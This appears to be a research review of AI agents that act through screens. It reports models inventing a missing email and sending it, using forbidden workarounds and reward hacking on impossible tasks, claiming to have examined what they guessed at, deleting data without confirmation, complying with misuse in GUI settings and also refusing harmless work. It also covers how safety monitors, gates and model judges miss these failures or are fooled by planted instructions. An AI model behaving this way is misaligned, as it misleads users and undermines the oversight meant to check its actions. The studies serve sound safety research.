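Models have become much better at locating things on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Google reported 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and a month later OpenAI reported 86.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking using a Python tool. Both scores are far above those of the small models in *HalluClear*. On OSWorld-Verified, a revision of OSWorld, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, compared with 72.4% for people. Newer models have since replaced all three.

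Precise pointing can still be hard for recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol with extended reasoning had the best score on the web and app questions in *AgentVQA*, at 47.0%. Without extended reasoning, it scored 16.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. These scores probably understate what the models can do on ordinary screens, because Gupta and colleagues removed questions that were too easy.

An experiment in *EGOUSEBENCH* gives some idea of how much agents could gain from better vision. In 30 tasks, the user's surroundings changed while the agent was working, and in half of them the change made an earlier choice wrong. Chen and colleagues compared agents that received only the video with agents that also received an alert and an accurate written description of the new scene. The extra help raised the success rate from 83.3% to 86.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra, from 43.3% to 56.7% for DeepSeek and from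 26.7% to 30.0% for Kimi.

DeepSeek and Kimi still failed often with the descriptions, which should have made the changes much easier to see. DeepSeek sometimes chose an object that had just come into view instead of the one the user had asked for. This suggests that better vision alone would not be enough for the weaker models. But the test is small and covers physical scenes, not screenshots.

Developers can also reduce misreadings by changing what they show a model. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from similar past tasks. Misread screens fell slightly, from 73.1% to 69.6%, but grounding errors rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. They then used small crops around the relevant element, chose examples that matched the current step and added examples of recovering from mistakes. With the same model, misread screens fell to 32.3% and grounding errors to 22.5%. The model still completed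 only 27.2% of the tasks, up from 18.3%.

Longer tasks can cancel out improvements in vision. If an agent misreads one screen in 1,000 and the errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of misreading at least one screen in a 500-step task. If its error rate then falls tenfold but its tasks grow to 5,000 steps, the chance is 39% again. The agent may notice some of these errors in time to correct them.

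Better vision is therefore removing many errors from short tasks, but it may not make agents safer overall if people then give them longer tasks and more authority. A benchmark could test this by reporting how often agents misread the screen just before an irreversible action, which none of the failure studies above reports.

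## Claude Opus 4.6 and safety training when the model works through a screen

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox. Sometimes it wrote an email itself, using invented information, and sent it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists this as overly agentic behaviour but also calls the information hallucinated. These labels suggest different faults. The agent may think it has seen the email, in which case it needs better perception, or it may know the email is missing and need to learn to say so.

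### A task with no honest solution

Anthropic started with ordinary computer tasks and altered the computer so that the intended solution was impossible. It also planted an obvious illicit shortcut, such as credentials that would get the agent past a login page. The agent should have reported the problem and waited for instructions.

Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it used other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models. When it had to tag an issue in a code repository that did not exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. When a web page's controls were broken, it often ran JavaScript instead, despite instructions to use only the graphical interface.

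Anthropic says only that Opus 4.6 "sometimes" invented the email. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.6 a hacking rate of 31.6% on screen tasks, even when it was told not to hack. That figure covers all kinds of workaround, so the invented email alone was probably much rarer. Every task was also designed to be impossible, which ordinary tasks seldom are.

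Instructions had an uneven effect on Opus 4.6. When working through a screen, it kept using workarounds even though its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, discouraged them. Anthropic found this concerning because earlier models had not done so. But on impossible coding problems, asking Opus 4.6 to report infeasible tasks cut its cheating from 50% to 23%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model released the same month, showed the reverse pattern. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it occasionally sent the same kind of invented email, and by default it used workarounds on the screen substantially more often than earlier models. A system prompt discouraging these workarounds easily reduced them. On the coding problems, instructions reduced Sonnet 4.6's cheating from 40% to 28%, a smaller improvement than for Opus 4.6. The prompts for coding and screen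 tasks may have differed in wording, but the results suggest that an agent that obeys an instruction in code may not obey a similar one on a screen.

Neither model was a weak screen agent. Both completed more than 72% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, about as many as people do.

If the missing email contained a supplier's delivery date, the recipient of the invented version would get a plausible date from the user's own account and might plan around it. Asking the user to confirm the email first might not catch the error, because a user who is delegating their email may not remember the original well enough to notice the difference.

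### Did the model see an email or fill a gap?

An agent that thought it saw the email would probably open it and click "Forward", so writing a new message suggests that the agent had found nothing to forward. This is not conclusive, because the agent could have believed it had read the email earlier and was retyping it.

The other workarounds also suggest that the agent had noticed the problem. An agent that creates a missing repository must have some idea that the repository is missing, and switching to JavaScript makes sense only if the agent has noticed that the page's controls don't work.

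Anthropic's review of the model's training offers some support for the explanation that the model misread the situation. Anthropic found hallucinations in some training runs, especially when a simulated user seemed to expect the model to have seen an input that was missing. A user who asks the model to forward an email also expects the email to be there, so the model might have come to believe it existed because the user did.

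A third explanation is that Opus 4.6 was trying to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes training runs in which that model speculated about how an unseen grader would check its work. In most of these runs, the model worked through a screen, often on a bare computer with one usable application. In one run, it had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, and it wondered whether the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date instead of asking the user what to do. Opus 4.6 could have reasoned the same way about an email it knew was missing, although these examples come from a different model during training.

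Researchers could separate a misreading from deliberate gap-filling by changing one thing at a time:

| Test | If the agent misread the inbox | If it knowingly filled a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pause it before it writes and ask whether the email is there | It says yes | It says no |
| Make the inbox display "No matching messages" in large type | It invents fewer emails | Little changes |
| Tell it that reporting a missing email counts as success | Little changes | It invents fewer emails |
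| Read its private reasoning | It describes the email as present | It mentions the absence or looks for a substitute |

None of these tests would be decisive by itself. Pausing the agent or telling it that a missing email is an acceptable finding might prompt it to look again. The agent's reasoning could also leave out the step that mattered.

Private reasoning can still reveal much more than the final answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case from training in which the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, the model noted that it had no clear view of the pattern and picked the answer that such puzzles usually have. It then told the user that it had looked at the pattern, and gave a geometric reason for its choice. Someone who saw only the answer would think the model had misperceived the pattern,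 but the reasoning shows that it knew it was guessing.

Anthropic also has tools for reading a model's internal state, including a natural language autoencoder, which translates the model's internal activity into text. Anthropic used it on a run in which Opus 5 fetched a web page by a method it had been told not to use. The translations contained words such as "deceptive", which suggests that the model registered what was wrong with its action. Researchers could use the same tool to look for signs that a model has registered an email as missing. The translations can be wrong, so they would be supporting evidence at best.

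Tests of other capable models also make it plausible that models fill gaps deliberately. Anthropic argues that early Claude models often left out important information because they had not noticed it, while recent ones increasingly notice it and fail to mention it. In one test, a model had to report a number from data that existing code handled badly, for example by counting broken measurements as zero. When models failed, they had usually noticed the problem and reported the number anyway.

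Opus 4.6 probably decided to fill a gap before it made up the email's content. The email is therefore weak evidence that the model misreads inboxes, and better evidence that a screen agent can read an inbox correctly and still send something false.

### Other agents that press on

Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied the same tendency across several developers' models. They call it blind goal-directedness, a bias towards pursuing a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop and covers three situations:

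- The context makes a harmless-sounding request harmful.
- The request is ambiguous, and the agent has to guess or ask.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible, as with the missing email.

The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's computer-use-preview. On average, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks. Other models judged the agents' behavior and agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time.

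Prompts that told the agents to be more careful lowered the rate, but a substantial risk remained. This is closer to what Anthropic saw with Opus 4.6 than with Sonnet 4.6. Prompting is worth trying because it takes little effort and sometimes works very well, but developers have to test it on each model.

The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the 80.8% does not estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The models are also old by now. The descriptions of how agents failed may stay relevant longer than the rate. Some agents concentrated on how to carry out a task without considering whether they should. Some justified an action by pointing out that the user had asked for it. Others recognised a problem in their written reasoning and then proceeded anyway. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would wrongly classify such a run as safe, because it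 would detect that the agent recognised the problem but not that it went ahead.

Perception errors could contribute to any of the three situations. An agent that overlooks a warning on the screen will miss the context that makes a request harmful, and it will seem indifferent to the warning. A high score on BLIND-ACT therefore doesn't show that an agent saw the problem and ignored it.

### Misuse that was rarer in text

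Anthropic's other finding concerns harmful requests. Before releasing a model, the company looks for bad behaviour by having another model, the auditor, interact with it in many invented scenarios. The main audit of Opus 4.6 consisted of about 2,400 investigations. In a small additional pilot, the auditor could also give Opus 4.6 a computer with a graphical interface and programs such as a word processor and a spreadsheet, and prepare files for it to work on.

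In this pilot, Opus 4.6 cooperated with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case it entered dangerous weapons information in a spreadsheet, and in another it helped with the accounts of what was strongly implied to be a violent criminal group. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical user interfaces). Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same environment.

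Two examples from a small pilot are too few to show how large the gap was. The results for Sonnet 4.6 are more persuasive because they include a direct comparison. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 completed simple spreadsheet tasks that clearly served criminal enterprises, but would refuse the same tasks outside a graphical interface. The model evidently had the relevant values or rules but did not apply them reliably when working through a screen.

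Sonnet 4.6 also refused some harmless requests when working through a screen. In one case, it declined to work with a company's password-protected personnel files even though the user had supplied the password. These refusals suggest that the screen did not simply make the model more permissive, since it should then have refused fewer harmless requests as well.

A standard model of decisions under uncertainty shows the difference. Suppose an AI gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses requests that score above a cutoff. The scores have a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests score higher on average.

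| Situation | Harmful requests accepted | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Averages 3 apart, cutoff halfway between them | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Averages still 3 apart, cutoff raised by 0.5 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Averages 2 apart, cutoff halfway between them | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Raising the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When both increase, as they seem to have for Sonnet 4.6, the more likely cause is that the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Training it to refuse more would then reduce misuse but increase needless refusals.

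Several things could blur the distinction. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in writing. On a screen, the harm may be spread over a brief instruction, the contents of a file and dozens of small actions, such as typing a number into a cell, that each look harmless. The model also has to recognise the harm from an image. Ordinary tool use probably doesn't fully explain this, because Anthropic found Sonnet 4.6's alignment more erratic on the screen than in other settings with tools.

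### Refusals with and without images

Studies of chat models help isolate the effect of images. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 test prompts covering 40 kinds of hazard. Each prompt pairs text with an image, and its full unsafe meaning is clear only from the two together. For example, the text "Should I drink this?" might appear beside a photograph of a bottle of bleach. The researchers also gave models the same requests in text alone.

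In general, the models were safer with text alone. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, gave more unsafe answers when the prompts included images, but GPT-4o was equally safe with or without them, so a model can learn to refuse as reliably when a danger is shown in a photograph as when it is described in text.

A model that does well on such a test can still misread the screen. Operator, which OpenAI built by training GPT-4o further, misread long strings.

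*MSTS* also reports that some models were safe by accident, giving harmless answers because they failed to understand even simple prompts. In a chat, a model that does not recognise a bottle of bleach may give a vague, harmless reply about checking the label, but an agent with the same poor vision might order the bottle.

When a model's perception improves, it may start to understand harmful requests that it used to miss, and comply with some of them. Its safety score could therefore fall because its vision got better, and a rising score could hide a growing risk. Developers need to measure whether a model understood the image separately from whether it gave a safe answer.

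### What later Claude models improved

Unapproved workarounds became much rarer within a few months. When instructed not to hack, Mythos Preview hacked on 3.8% of the screen tasks, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6 (*Section 4a*). In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 used workarounds less than any earlier Claude model, whether the prompt encouraged them, discouraged them or did neither. If the test was the same, Opus 4.8's rate with a discouraging prompt was below 3.8%.

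Comparisons with the February results need more caution. Anthropic dates this test to the release of Mythos Preview, although it had described a very similar one for Opus 4.6. The accompanying coding test also seems to have changed, since Anthropic originally reported cheating rates for Opus 4.6 of 50% without instructions and 23% with them, while *Section 4a* lists 45.0% and 37.5%. The improvement on the screen-based test is too large for changes like these to explain easily, but its exact size is uncertain.

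Opus 4.8 did not improve in the same way on text prompts that mentioned something absent from the conversation, such as a missing attachment. Across 500 such prompts, it invented content somewhat more often than Mythos Preview and about as often as Opus 4.7. Its better behaviour on impossible screen tasks therefore probably did not come from a general improvement in noticing or admitting gaps. OpenAI saw a similar pattern with missing images, when a model that had become more honest overall became less honest about charts it had not received.

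By July, Anthropic's main audit included real graphical computers and a separate score for misaligned behaviour on them. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no significant regressions in the group of scores that includes this one. Reckless use of tools fell significantly. Input hallucination, a score for misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages, rose slightly, but within the expected noise. This score comes closer than the others to measuring perception, but it counts both misread and invented content and does not separate screenshots from text.

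Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports the best audit results of any model up to that point. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it was given. Anthropic had also expanded its alignment tests with scenarios based on real incidents and a larger number of impossible tasks.

The results for harmful requests were less encouraging. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8 was better at refusing malicious requests to agents, and Opus 5 did about as well or better. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that, in coding and computer-use tests, the model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often.

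Opus 5.5 was more willing to help with both good and bad requests, as if its threshold for refusing had been raised, whereas Sonnet 4.6 more often refused good requests and helped with bad ones. Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it applies in its products, so users would encounter less of this behaviour. The result also combines coding with computer use, so it does not show whether working through a screen weakened refusals.

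Impossible tasks test whether an agent stops when no solution exists, so better results on them do not imply that the agent reads the screen more accurately. An agent could stop on every impossible task and still click the wrong one of two similar buttons on a task that can be solved.

### When refusal training works and the agent still does harm

An agent might delete a production database even though it has read the row correctly and knows it should not. It might also delete the database because it mistakes production for staging and believes it is deleting a disposable copy.

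An incident in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 resembles the first case. The model received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. It quoted the reminder in its reasoning, decided that the user's request in the previous turn was good enough, and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic could find the fault by reading the reasoning, and a developer could train against it by rewarding the model for stopping to ask for confirmation.

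In the second case, there is no such argument to correct because the agent believes it is following the rule, so training it to refuse more firmly would not help.

A simple calculation shows when each problem matters most. Let *r* be the share of harmful actions that an agent recognises as harmful, and *f* the share of those that it refuses. If the agent carries out every harmful action it fails to recognise, then:

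*share of harmful actions carried out = 1 − r × f*

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Harmful actions recognised (*r*) | Refused once recognised (*f*) | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 99% | 6.0% |
| 95% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0% |

Better refusal training prevents most of the harm when refusals carry over badly to the screen. Once they carry over well, making them perfect prevents little more, because almost all the remaining harm comes from actions that the agent did not recognise as harmful. An agent can read every word correctly and still fail to recognise a harmful action because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, so misreading is only one part of *r*.

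The calculation also shows why a high refusal rate is incomplete evidence of safety. Most refusal tests use requests that are meant to be recognisably harmful, which keeps *r* close to 1. They would not include a legitimate request to delete a staging row.

Researchers could measure the two problems separately by giving an agent the same harmful task in three forms: a written request to a chat model, a screen presented as a text list of its elements, and an ordinary screenshot. If the refusal rate fell between the first form and the second, the cause would be something about acting through an interface. If it fell only between the second and the third, the cause would be the image. Researchers could then add a correct written description to the screenshot to test whether the agent had misread the image or had stopped applying its safety training to images. An agent that had misread the image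 should now refuse, but if it still complied, reading images more accurately would not fix the problem.

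## Two systems that check what the agent saw before it acts

Having an agent look at the screen again before it deletes a database row, to make sure it has the right bin icon, helps less than it seems to, because the model that misread the screen is also checking it. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) call this self-policing circular in *Visual Confused Deputy*. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) turn the same argument into a rule that the component that proposes an action cannot also certify the fact that authorises it.

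The value of a second reading depends on how often it repeats the first mistake. Suppose an agent misreads one screen in 100. If its second reading were independent of the first, both would be wrong on one screen in 10,000. But if the second reading repeats the mistake 80% of the time, both are wrong on one screen in 125. Repetition seems likely for at least some errors, because models in the binding experiments made more mistakes when objects looked alike, and a second reading doesn't change how alike the objects look.

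Both teams therefore put the check outside the agent. Liu and colleagues' system examines the part of the screen around each click, while Zhang and colleagues' system requires evidence from sources such as the page's code.

### A deputy that acts on the wrong object

The term "confused deputy" is older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial computer-sharing service. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory to keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler's permission covered that file too, so it overwrote the billing records. It was acting for both the user and the company, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for which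 file.

A screen agent is also a deputy. It works with the user's login, and a click applies that login to whatever is at the chosen coordinates. Liu and colleagues define a visual confused deputy event as one in which the model means to click one element, based on the screen it perceives, but its coordinates belong to a different element on the real screen. They name three causes:

- The model makes a grounding error and picks the wrong place.
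- Someone tampers with the screenshot, which can redirect the agent's clicks.
- The screen changes between the screenshot and the click.

The analogy is loose, because Hardy's compiler wrote to the file it was given but used the wrong authority, whereas a misreading agent uses the right authority on the wrong object. Hardy proposed capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it, so a program cannot apply permission for one file to another. An agent can still get some of this protection if it selects a button by its identifier in the page's code, because the click then goes to that button even if it has moved.

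### Where the 56.7% figure comes from

Liu and colleagues state that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target, across 369 tasks. They cite *OSWorld-MCP*, by Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), a benchmark that measures how many tasks an agent completes, how well it chooses between tools and clicks, and how many steps it takes, but not how many clicks miss. The 56.7% is almost certainly the task failure rate of the best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which completed 43.3% of the tasks when it had tools and up to 50 steps. Jia and colleagues also left out eight of the 369 tasks.

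A task can fail without a missed click, for instance because the agent runs out of steps or chooses the wrong tool. The number is also implausible as a rate of missed clicks, because an agent that hit its target 43.3% of the time would make ten accurate clicks in a row only about once in 4,300 attempts.

The paper's argument for an external check holds despite this mistake, because a single wrong click can delete a database. But we still don't know how often agents click the wrong thing in ordinary use.

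### Judging the picture and the reason separately

Liu and colleagues built a check that intercepts each click just before it happens. The check receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the agent's written reasoning.

One part of the check cuts out a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click. A small model compares this square with reference images of permitted and restricted buttons, such as a grey "Cancel" and a red "Delete All", and finds the closest match. The other part compares the agent's reasoning with short descriptions of safe and dangerous actions, such as saving a document or disabling a firewall. If the closest match in either part is restricted or dangerous, the check blocks the click. This takes about 14 milliseconds.

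The main test used 260 screenshots of professional software. For each screenshot, the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones. The check blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones, for an F1 score of 0.915. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of blocked clicks that were wrong, with recall *R*, the share of wrong clicks that the check blocked:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

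Here, precision (*P*) is about 0.96 and recall (*R*) is 0.874. Precision is this high partly because three out of four clicks in the test were wrong. If an agent in ordinary use got one click in 100 wrong, then in 10,000 clicks the same check would block about 87 of the 100 wrong clicks and about 1,109 of the 9,900 correct ones. Precision would fall to 7% and F1 to about 0.13. A task with 50 correct clicks would trigger five or six false alarms, which is too many for routine work. The check could still be worthwhile if developers applied it only to a few dangerous buttons.

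Real wrong clicks may also be harder to detect than simulated ones. In the photographs that Xu and colleagues used, misbound answers tended to come from an object next to the target. On a screen, the button next to the target often looks much like it. The check did worst on programs with small, similar toolbar icons, including PowerPoint and Blender, where its accuracy was 75%.

Each part fails when used alone. Liu and colleagues tested 20 clicks on plain grey buttons with labels such as "Send" and "Confirm". The picture part missed all ten dangerous clicks because the buttons looked harmless. The reasoning part classified all 20 correctly, since "Sending stolen API keys to external server" is easy to distinguish from sending a weekly update.

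On the professional software, however, the reasoning part used alone blocked every click, right or wrong. Instructions for these programs, such as selecting a mapping mode, are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Added to the picture part, the reasoning part raised F1 from 0.889 to 0.915 by catching 34 more wrong clicks without blocking any more correct ones. This must have been a more selective version of the reasoning part, because one that blocked everything would have blocked the correct clicks too.

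The reasoning part looks for dangerous intentions, which an agent that has misread the screen usually doesn't have. If the agent confuses the production and staging rows, the picture part is unlikely to help either, because the two bin icons look the same and the square around each one may not include the row's name. In 13 scenarios based on the OS-Harm benchmark, the check blocked all seven harmful clicks, but in only one of those did the agent hit the wrong target, clicking "Install Now" when it meant to click "Cancel". The check blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous.

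### Looking again just before the click

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* points out that this check does not test whether the screen has changed since the screenshot, even though such changes are one of the three causes. In ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and reached 13.23 at its longest.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on web pages that changed during this gap, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change. In one test, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. Agents that selected elements through the page's code often coped when the layout moved, but this didn't help with the price change, because they could still find the "Buy" button after the ticket had gone over the user's limit.

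Their remedy is software that records changes to the page's code and layout while the agent is deciding. If anything has changed by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the time in which a change could go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

The system in the desktop study instead takes a new screenshot just before the agent clicks and compares it with the old one, both around the target and across the rest of the screen. It also checks for suspicious new windows. The comparison takes less than a tenth of a second. The system stopped all 180 simulated attacks that visibly changed the screen, but almost none of those that left it looking identical.

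The software raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 11%. It cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels change outside the target area, so a video or moving advertisement on the page would probably make it cancel clicks constantly.

A pixel comparison does not interpret the screen, so it is unaffected by the agent's misreading but also cannot detect it. If the agent has paired "staging" with production's bin and the table has not changed, the click will go through.

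### Evidence for one payment email

Zhang and colleagues start from action-critical facts. A fact is action-critical if changing it alone would change the decision to allow an action, block it or ask the user. The recipient of a payment request is action-critical, but the colour of an icon in an email's header rarely is.

They want to prevent what they call hallucination-to-action conversion, in which an unsupported claim from the model satisfies, replaces or hides a condition for an action, and so changes what the agent does. A claim is unsupported if it is false, if nothing in the observation establishes it, or if it rests only on untrusted content, such as text on an unknown website.

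Suppose a user tells an agent to email Dana Reyes in accounts, attach a supplier's invoice and ask her to pay it. The contact list also includes Dana Reeves, who works for another company, and the agent misreads the name. The system would handle the email in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an email to Dana Reeves, with its text and attachment.
2. An action schema lists the facts that must hold for this type of action. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the text must reflect what the user wants and the attachment must be allowed.
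3. Separate checkers look for evidence. They read the page's code, run text recognition on the screenshot and consult the accessibility tree, a description of the page's elements that browsers provide for screen readers. They record each finding in a certificate, which gives its type, value, location, source, checker, confidence and time, with a label for how trustworthy the source is.
4. A gate, which is a program with fixed rules, compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the email only if every fact has an acceptable certificate. It asks the user if evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing.

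The trusted sources are the user's instruction, information from the browser or operating system about where content came from, and approved lists kept outside the page. None of them supports sending this email to Dana Reeves, so the gate blocks it. The gate never accepts the agent's own text as evidence, even a convincing explanation of its choice.

### How often the gate could be wrong

Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on how often an unsupported claim could get an action through. In simplified notation:

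*P(wrongly allowed) ≤ s + b + Σ ε(p)*

Here *s* is the probability that the schema omits an action-critical fact, and *b* is the probability that a software fault lets the action bypass the gate. For each unsupported fact *p*, *ε(p)* is the probability that the checkers certify it anyway. The symbol *Σ* means the sum of these probabilities.

Suppose *s* is 1%, *b* is 0.1%, and the checkers wrongly certify a bad recipient 0.5% of the time. The limit is then 1.6%. If the agent drafts 1,000 payment emails a week and gets the recipient wrong in 20 of them, at most 0.32 misdirected emails a week would get through on average, or about one every three weeks.

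If the attachment is also wrong, and the checkers wrongly certify a bad attachment 2% of the time, the published limit rises to 3.6%. That limit is correct but looser than necessary, because a second mistake gives the gate another reason to block the email. The gate must accept every fact on the list, so the email can get through only if the checkers are wrong about both facts. That cannot happen more often than the rarer of the two errors, which here is 0.5%. Replacing the sum of the two error rates with the smaller one brings the limit back to 1.6%.

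In this example, most of the risk comes from facts missing from the schema. Even perfect checkers would lower the limit only from 1.6% to 1.1%.

### Testing the gate

Zhang and colleagues audited 500 tasks, found 1,103 unsupported claims about action-critical facts, and counted how many led to an unsafe action.

| System | Claims that led to an unsafe action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no protection | 1,103 | 100% |
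| Agent with safety instructions in its prompt | 547 | 49.6% |
| Agent with the gate | 0 | 0% |

The two extremes follow largely from the audit's design. Nothing blocked the actions the unprotected agent proposed. The researchers also used the trust labels on a claim's certificates to judge whether the claim was supported, and the gate uses the same labels to decide what to block.

Across a larger set of 4,805 unsafe tasks, safety instructions failed to stop 51% of the unsafe actions that came from planted commands and 86% of those that came from false beliefs. This supports the argument that telling an agent to be careful does little about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

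A better test of the gate had the checkers extract their own evidence. In 200 end-to-end tasks, 140 unsafe and 60 harmless, the gate allowed no unsafe actions and all the harmless tasks succeeded. The researchers give an upper bound of 2.67% for the true rate of unsafe actions, based on only the unsafe tasks because the harmless ones could not have produced an unsafe action. In another 120 tasks in a real browser, the gate allowed none of the 85 unsafe actions, with an upper bound of 4.3%.

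The researchers wrote these tasks themselves, and half of the 140 unsafe ones contained planted instructions, so most of the evidence concerns deliberate deception. The evidence is also encouraging for honest misreadings, because the gate's decisions don't depend on what the agent believes or why. But a test using mistakes that an agent makes naturally on crowded screens would be more convincing.

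### Using another model as the judge

A second model could judge proposed actions without any certificates or schemas. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 in five ways.

| Type of judge | Unsafe actions allowed | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions | 99.3% | 84.9% |
| List of facts to check | 91.0% | About 85% |
| Written verdict on each fact | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 87.6% | 100% |
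| Second round of questioning | 79.3% | 71.4% |

Four of the five judges approved unsafe actions about as readily as harmless ones, or more so. Taking a majority vote did not reduce the errors, so they were not just random.

These results are too poor to be typical of model judges. In another test, GPT-5.4 received instructions modelled on a security system called Progent and blocked all 40 ordinary unsafe actions. It allowed seven of the 30 unsafe actions that the researchers had designed to fool it, mostly when the user's own instruction named a plausible but untrusted website. The same model can evidently judge poorly or fairly well, depending on its instructions and the cases it receives.

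The experiments also do not show whether a different model would notice that the agent had misread the screen. Four of the five judges in the table worked on tasks from AgentDojo, a tool-use benchmark without screenshots. A judge that looks at the image independently might do better, although different models can make the same mistakes. For now, a judge's verdict seems more suitable as an additional reason to block an action than as the only basis for allowing it.

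### What can still get through

None of these researchers tested the console with a production row and a staging row, but their designs suggest what would happen.

| Agent's mistake | New screenshot before the click | Picture and reasoning check | Certificates and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a staging row and clicks production's bin | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it if the page's code links each bin to its row |
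| Misreads an identifier and types the wrong one | Misses it | Misses it, because it checks only clicks | Catches it if the schema requires the identifier to be staging's |
| Pairs "staging" with production's bin | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it if the page's code links each bin to its row |
| Clicks after the rows have moved | Catches it | Probably misses it | Catches it if the certificates are recent enough |
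| Aims at staging's bin and hits production's | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it if the page's code links each bin to its row |

Certificates cover the most cases, but only under certain conditions. If the code labels both bins just "Delete", the checkers may confirm that the chosen place has a delete button without establishing which row it deletes.

Two checkers can also make the same mistake. If each fails on 1% of screens and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%. If half of each checker's failures come from the same blurred screens, both fail on at least 0.5%, 50 times as often. Zhang and colleagues found that when the gate used only one checker, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs got through. In a separate test, two checkers that lacked the researchers' security fixes were both vulnerable, and all 100 combined attacks succeeded. Adding checkers therefore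 helps only if each is fairly reliable and they fail for different reasons.

Another risk is that the schema leaves out a fact that needs checking. In the payment email, suppose the agent chooses the correct recipient but misreads the invoice and asks for £8,140 instead of £1,840. The email schema requires the text to reflect what the user wants, and the user does want to pay the invoice. Unless the schema also requires the amount to match the invoice, the gate could find valid certificates for everything it checks and allow the email.

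When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools, it included 46% of the 50 facts that experts considered necessary, or 88% under looser matching. Adversarial testing raised this to 96%, and expert review, which took less than a minute of expert time per tool, raised it to 100%. But the 100% is measured against the experts' own list, so it doesn't account for any necessary facts they forgot.

Harm can also build up over several steps. Liu and colleagues judge each click separately and acknowledge that they could miss harm from a series of harmless-looking clicks. Certificates could have a similar problem. Suppose an agent misreads an address and saves it in the user's contacts, and the gate allows this because adding a contact seems harmless. A week later, the agent emails an invoice to that address. If the recipient checker relies on the contact list, the agent's own mistake now counts as evidence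 that the address is correct. Zhang and colleagues simulated attackers who retried up to five times after a rejection, and none succeeded, but a false record that passes the gate once is a different problem.

The gate also makes agents less useful. In the browser test, it allowed 30 of 35 harmless actions and referred the other five to the user because it could not verify the website. When the researchers removed either text recognition or the accessibility tree, success on harmless tasks fell to 66.7%. A strict gate would interrupt someone who wants to pay a new supplier through an unfamiliar website. If it interrupted users often, they might start approving its requests without reading them, as they might with an agent's own confirmation requests.

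Each organisation that uses the picture and reasoning check needs reference images and descriptions that suit its software. When Liu and colleagues ran one test with descriptions from a different benchmark, the check blocked every harmless instruction.

### Robots have no page code to consult

A website's code provides a second description of what is on the screen, but a robot looking at a kitchen table has no equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did not test their system on robots.

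*GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for robot arms, takes a related approach. A vision-language model writes short notes about what has happened, such as which container hides a cube. Software then compares each claim in the notes with evidence from the camera, mostly the output of a separate object detector, and accepts, postpones, corrects or rejects it.

In one example, the model generated a claim that the robot had pressed a button, but the detector still found the button in every frame. The software postponed accepting the claim, and the robot tried again. The software accepted the claim once the button had disappeared under the gripper.

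GAMMA succeeded in 66.0% of attempts across 16 memory tasks. An earlier kind of system, in which a model selects and interprets key images, succeeded in 42.4%. The same robot controller reached 84.1% when given perfect instructions. These figures measure task completion, and the researchers did not test whether the checks prevent dangerous movements.

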